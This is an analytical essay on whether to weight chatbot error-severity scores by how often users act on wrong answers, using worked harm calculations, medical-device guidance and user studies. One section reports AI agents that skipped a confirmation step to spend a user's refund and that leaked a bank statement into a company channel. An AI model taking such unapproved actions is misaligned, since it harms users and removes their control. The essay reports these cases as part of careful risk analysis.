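Multiplying averages across all users can badly underestimate harm if the people who rely most on a chatbot also have the most to lose. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 wrong answers go to people for whom a wrong answer raises the chance of a mistake by 0.10 and a mistake costs £10. The other 100 go to people for whom the increase is 0.50 and a mistake costs £1,000. If nobody catches the mistakes, the expected loss is 900 × 0.10 × £10 + 100 × 0.50 × £1,000 = £50,900. The average increase is 0.14 and the average cost of a mistake is £109, so multiplying the averages gives 1,000 × 0.14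 × £109 = £15,260, less than a third of the expected loss.

The remedy is to calculate the expected harm for each group separately and then add the results, as with types of error, because both the effect and the loss can vary between groups. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about teaching. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, 66% of the tutors' decisions and 75.5% of the online workers' were wrong too. These figures include decisions that would have been wrong anyway, so they don't measure the effect of the AI's suggestion. But the two groups did not differ significantly without AI, so the effect was probably around 9 or 10 percentage points larger for the online workers.

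The same advice can also harm one user far more than another. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) proposes using each user's circumstances to judge the likelihood of harm, and gives the example of advising someone with no income to take on major debt. Its 1-to-7 scale can help an analyst decide which groups to separate, but it can't replace a probability in the formula.

Questions should also be grouped by their stakes. A medicines chatbot could have separate categories for doses of high-risk drugs, ordinary side effects and pharmacy opening hours, each with its own error rate, effect and loss. Abbas and colleagues want any maximum probability set for a severe harm to apply to every affected group, so that a few people don't face a high risk while the average stays low.

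Dividing the data into too many groups makes the results unreliable. With 100 people who saw a wrong answer and 100 who had no AI, the margin of error on the effect can be about 14 percentage points either way. It is better to start with a few groups that are likely to differ in reliance or loss, and to use the overall effect with a wider range for groups too small to measure.

### Harm from right answers

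The formula covers only wrong answers, but a right answer can also do harm if it stops people from looking further. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which a patient may have a severe condition that needs treatment, a mild one that benefits slightly from it, or one that makes treatment harmful. Without AI, it is worth running tests to find out which. The AI identifies the severe condition perfectly but can't tell the other two apart. The decision-maker stops testing after either answer, and the value of the treatment decisions falls by about 17.6%, although the savings on tests exceed that loss.

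An analyst who counted only wrong answers would miss the harm in this case, because the AI gave none. To detect it, a developer has to compare people's overall results with and without the AI, including the cases where the AI was right.

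## Should severity scores be weighted by reliance?

An evaluator should report the severity of errors both unweighted and weighted by how much the errors affect people's decisions. The weighted figure estimates expected harm. Most objections to weighting are good arguments against publishing the weighted figure alone, but not against calculating it.

### The case for weighting

Jones and colleagues argue that, for many risks, an unreliable AI system can do harm only to the extent that people adopt its conclusions or act on its advice. Two chatbots that make the same number of equally severe errors can therefore do very different amounts of harm.

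*If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots regularly, describes a chatbot telling one participant to put ethanol on laboratory frogs to make sure they were sterile, which would have killed the frogs. Participants treated most hallucinations as a routine nuisance, but they put outputs like this in a separate category because asking the chatbot again can't undo the damage. Someone who works with frogs would probably spot the mistake, while a student in their first week might not. The advice is equally severe in both cases, but it is more likely to cause harm when the student receives it.

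A developer who can't fix every error at once needs to know which ones people act on. Adding up errors by severity alone gives every error a reliance weight of one, as if everybody followed it. The ranking would be correct if people followed all errors equally often, but they don't. In Denecke and Gabarron's study, 11% of people believed a crude false reply about heartburn and 36% believed a more plausible one about headaches.

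Weighting by reliance matters less when errors differ greatly in severity. The threefold difference between reliance rates of 11% and 36% is small compared with the range in the voriconazole model, where a severe case counted as 875 times as bad as a minor one. At those values, a severe error that 11% of people act on does far more harm than a minor one that 36% act on. Weighting mainly reorders errors that are about equally severe, or lowers the rank of an error that almost nobody would act on.

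### Weights go out of date

A reliance weight measured for one model may be wrong for the next model. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people who saw an AI tool make more errors used it less, and the difficulty of the tasks on which it made errors had no significant effect. People will therefore probably rely on a model more as it improves. Ibrahim and colleagues add that the mistakes of more capable systems are harder to detect because their outputs are more convincing.

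Suppose a chatbot's error rate falls from 4% to 2%, but a wrong answer's effect on the probability of a wrong action rises from 0.20 to 0.35. The number of wrong actions caused by errors then falls only from 8 to 7 per 1,000 answers. A company that still used the old weight of 0.20 would calculate 4 and report that harm had halved.

Reliance can also change while the model stays the same. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study of a programming agent, which carries out tasks as well as giving advice. Experienced users were more likely to let it act without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often. These changes have opposite effects on the chance of a mistake getting through, so a developer can't guess whether the weight should go up or down.

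The remedy is to remeasure reliance after each major change to the model or interface, and to report a full-reliance case, with the effect set to one. In the example, the full-reliance figure falls from 40 to 20 per 1,000 answers. It overstates the harm from both models, but it doesn't go out of date when users change their habits.

### Distrust and disclaimers

A developer could improve its weighted score by making users trust the product less. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, each wrong answer causes an average of 0.30 extra wrong decisions, and each right answer prevents an average of 0.12. Out of 1,000 answers, the wrong ones cause 15 wrong decisions and the right ones prevent 114, a net benefit of 99. The developer then adds so many warnings that both effects fall by two thirds. The wrong answers now cause 5 wrong decisions, but the right ones prevent only 38, so the net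 benefit falls to 33.

The lower harm figure is accurate, since the chatbot misleads fewer people, but presenting it as evidence of a better chatbot would be misleading. If the company also has to publish the error rate, readers can see that the answers have not improved. The follow rate for right answers would show how often people now ignore correct answers.

Unweighted scores can mislead the public too. *Safe for Whom?* cites critics who warn of "safety-washing", in which a company uses narrow capability tests to make a model look safe without examining its effects on users.

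A company that adds a disclaimer should lower the weight only if it has measured that people follow wrong answers less often. Blanchard and colleagues review an experiment that tested three ways of reducing overreliance on language models. All three worked in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally did not make people's reliance more appropriate, and some participants became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) advises manufacturers that changing a device's design usually works better than changing its label or the training, because users may not have the label at hand when they need it and may forget the training.

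A reliance weight doesn't shift the blame to users, as some people worry, because estimating what people will do is different from deciding who is responsible. A road engineer who estimates that 30% of drivers will miss a badly placed sign isn't excusing whoever put it there. Similarly, if only 5% of patients would follow the answer "once a day" and one of them has a stroke, the developer is no less responsible for that answer.

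### Vulnerable users

Average harm can be low even when a few people are seriously harmed. *Safe for Whom?* shows that an answer's safety rating can depend heavily on who receives it. The researchers collected answers to questions about health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another language model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first with no information about the user and then with a user profile. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") without a profile, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the profile described a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with a low income, large debts and little support.

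The exact scores are uncertain because the researchers did not check the model's ratings against human experts' ratings. But the drop appeared for all three chatbots and both subjects. It also remained when the question included up to five personal details, so users can't fully solve the problem by telling the chatbot more about themselves.

Reliance also differs between people. In Shaw and Nave's first study, someone whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher than another person's had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer.

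Evaluators should therefore report weighted harm by group and pay most attention to the group with the highest figure. They could define groups by age, illness or income, or by signs in users' conversations, such as emotional attachment, which Sharma and colleagues looked for in conversations with Claude. If a group is too small to measure reliably, evaluators can take the cautious approach of assuming that everyone in it acts on the wrong answer.

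### Reliance is hard to measure

The main official argument for relying on severity comes from the FDA's 2016 guidance. The agency considers severity more meaningful than probability for mistakes in using a medical device, because the probability is very hard to determine and manufacturers can't anticipate many of the mistakes until they watch people use the device. The agency revised the guidance in August 2026, but Research Collective, a consultancy on how people use medical devices, says the central approach is unchanged.

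The forms that manufacturers fill in reflect this view. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026) presents FDA's table for analysing the risks of use. The table has columns for the possible mistake, the resulting harm and its severity, but none for probability. ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering society, had pointed out the same gap in comments to FDA and asked the agency to consider aligning its terms with ISO 14971, which covers both probability and severity.

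Strochlic and Wiklund, two specialists at the safety company UL, defend the focus on severity. They argue that a manufacturer shouldn't dismiss a mistake just because it is very unlikely, since the consequences are what matter for protecting people.

FDA's argument is a good reason not to drop a severe error because of a low estimate of reliance, but a weaker reason not to estimate reliance at all. FDA's difficulty is partly that manufacturers don't know in advance what mistakes users will make, but a developer who has found a wrong answer knows what the mistake would be and can show the answer to volunteers and count how many accept it. FDA also defines a use error as something the manufacturer did not expect the user to do, whereas a patient who follows a chatbot's wrong dose is using the product as intended.

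FDA also considers evidence about how likely people are to make a mistake, although the table has no column for it. It uses severity to decide which tasks need attention, and this evidence then affects whether it asks for tests with users. Fiala and Maiorana give the example of a new blood lancet. Misuse could do serious harm, but the lancet needs no such test because it is simple and similar ones have been on the market for years. An infusion pump with a new touch screen does need one, partly because users have made mistakes with such devices before.

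Where reliance is uncertain, the developer should give a range. Leaving reliance out is equivalent to setting it to one, which is usually too high, and the uncertainty remains.

### When no user decides

AI agents can act without waiting for a person's decision. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a woman who asked an agent just to find a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. The agent skipped the usual confirmation step and spent her refund on an order. Another agent confused the names of two chats and posted an entrepreneur's bank statement in a company-wide channel.

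When an AI acts directly, such as by placing an order, the evaluator should set the reliance weight to one, because an error takes effect whether or not anybody believes it. Whether the user can still cancel the order affects the chance of catching the mistake in time, which is a separate term in the formula for expected harm.

Asking users for approval may not change the weight much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of its programming agent's requests. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so this figure doesn't show how often people approve harmful ones. If they approved harmful requests at the same rate, the weight would be 0.97. Anthropic suggests that reviewing requests can become a habit, and says that letting the agent work without these approvals did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested.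 An evaluator would need evidence that users refuse harmful requests before assuming that a human check makes such a product much safer.

### Harm from belief and harm to others

Some errors do harm before anyone acts. If a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that her symptoms mean she has cancer, she may spend a terrible week waiting for her doctor's appointment. Seeing the doctor is the right decision, so a score that counts only wrong decisions would record no harm. An evaluator can include this harm by counting the people who believe the error and estimating the harm the belief itself causes.

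Other errors harm people who never saw the answer. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts code with a security flaw. The programmer relied on the AI, so a reliance weight still makes sense as long as the loss includes the harm to customers whose data leaks. If a chatbot falsely calls a named man a criminal, his reputation may suffer merely because readers believe it, and the loss should include that harm.

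A score that adds up errors will miss some long-term effects, even if it is weighted by reliance, because those effects don't come from a particular wrong answer. Ibrahim and colleagues cite experiments in which people who wrote with a language model's help produced less varied ideas, even after they stopped using it. They also warn that people may lose skills they no longer practise.

### Counting the benefits

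A score that measures only harm leaves out the benefit of right answers. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Gideon Nave says the goal should be for people to benefit when AI is right without losing out when it is wrong. The article also says that deferring to AI can be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people. Reducing reliance is therefore not always an improvement.

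The results of Shaw and Nave's first study make it possible to estimate when access to a chatbot does more harm than good. Access raised accuracy by 25.2 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 14.3 points when it was wrong. If *q* is the share of questions on which the chatbot is wrong:

*Change in accuracy = (1 − q) × 25.2 − q × 14.3*

The change is zero when *q* = 25.2 ÷ (25.2 + 14.3), or about 0.64. On those questions, access to the chatbot would lower average accuracy only if the chatbot were wrong more than about 64% of the time.

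This break-even point is high because most people got the questions wrong alone, so they had much to gain from right answers and less to lose from wrong ones. It is therefore not a safe error rate for chatbots in general. The third study shows how much the result depends on people's accuracy without AI. The break-even error rate was about 69% for participants who got no accuracy bonus or feedback, who were right 42.4% of the time without AI. It was about 47% for those who got both, who were right 64.2% of the time without AI. All three figures also assume that people would respond to a better or worse chatbot as they did to one that was wrong about half the time.

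The calculation also treats every mistake as equally costly. A chatbot might mostly prevent small mistakes, such as taking a tablet an hour late, and occasionally cause a serious one, such as leaving out half the daily dose. If a mistake it causes costs *k* times as much as a mistake it prevents, the break-even error rate becomes:

*Break-even error rate = 25.2 ÷ (25.2 + 14.3 × k)*

| Cost of a mistake caused, compared with one prevented (*k*) | Break-even error rate |
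|---|---|
| The same | 64% |
| 10 times as high | 15% |
| 100 times as high | 1.7% |
| 1,000 times as high | 0.18% |

A chatbot that is right 98% of the time would raise people's accuracy and still do more harm than good if the mistakes it caused were 100 times as severe as the ones it prevented. To check for this, an evaluator has to record the severity of both the mistakes that wrong answers cause and those that right answers prevent.

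### Which score suits which purpose?

Hardly anyone has argued about whether to weight AI severity scores by reliance, so most published positions come from people who work on medical devices.

| Purpose | Score that fits best |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to release a product | Both |
| Deciding which errors to fix first | Weighted harm, with severe errors handled separately |
| Reporting to the public | Both, with the error rate |
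| Reviewing an incident | Raw severity, with a record of what the person did |

When deciding whether to release a product, a developer can start by assuming that everyone will follow every answer. If the product would still be acceptable, the developer doesn't need to measure reliance first. If it wouldn't, the developer needs evidence that people reject the dangerous answers, and should compare the harm, weighted by reliance, with the benefits. FDA's approach supports the first step because it uses severity to identify the tasks that need closer study. Ibrahim and colleagues' proposal to judge AI by what happens to users, and not just by what it writes, supports the second.

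Weighting is most useful for deciding which errors to fix first. The table below uses invented figures for a medicines chatbot and assumes that nobody catches the mistakes.

| Error | Errors per month | Effect | Loss per wrong decision | Loss if everyone acts on it | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take 20 tablets at once" | 200 | 0.01 | £5,000 | £1,000,000 | £10,000 |
| "Take apixaban once a day" | 1,000 | 0.20 | £350 | £350,000 | £70,000 |
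| Wrong opening hours for the pharmacy | 5,000 | 0.60 | £5 | £25,000 | £15,000 |

A plain error count would put the opening hours first, and assuming full reliance would put the overdose first. Weighted harm puts the wrong dosing frequency first, sensibly, because people are much more likely to believe it than the overdose. But it also puts the overdose last, below the opening hours, and that ranking depends on an effect of only 0.01. If the true figure were 0.08, perhaps because some patients are confused or frightened, the overdose's weighted loss would be £80,000 and it would come first.

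Emergo by UL, a medical device consultancy, recommends acting on every use error of moderate or high severity and using likelihood to decide what kind of fix each one needs. A chatbot can make far more kinds of error than most devices, so a developer may not be able to fix them all at once. The developer could still fix every known error above a set severity level, whatever its reliance weight, and prioritize the rest by weighted harm.

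The public needs both kinds of figure, partly because one is easier for outsiders to check than the other. Anyone with access to a chatbot can test its error rate, but the company holds most of the data on what users do with the answers. If a company published only a weighted score, people would have to take the reliance figure on trust. Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that an ordinary user can't tell what a benchmark score of 85% means, and call for simpler summaries. For example, a medicines company could write that its chatbot gets 2 in 100 questions about doses wrong, and that about one in five people who see a wrong dose take it.

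In an incident review, the reviewer can often find out whether the person acted, so weighting the score by average reliance would add nothing and could make a near miss look unimportant. The frogs survived, but the laboratory should still record the ethanol advice as severe, because the next person to receive it might follow it. The reviewer should also note who checked the answer and how they recognised the mistake. If only one experienced colleague could have caught it, the laboratory needs another safeguard for when that person is away.
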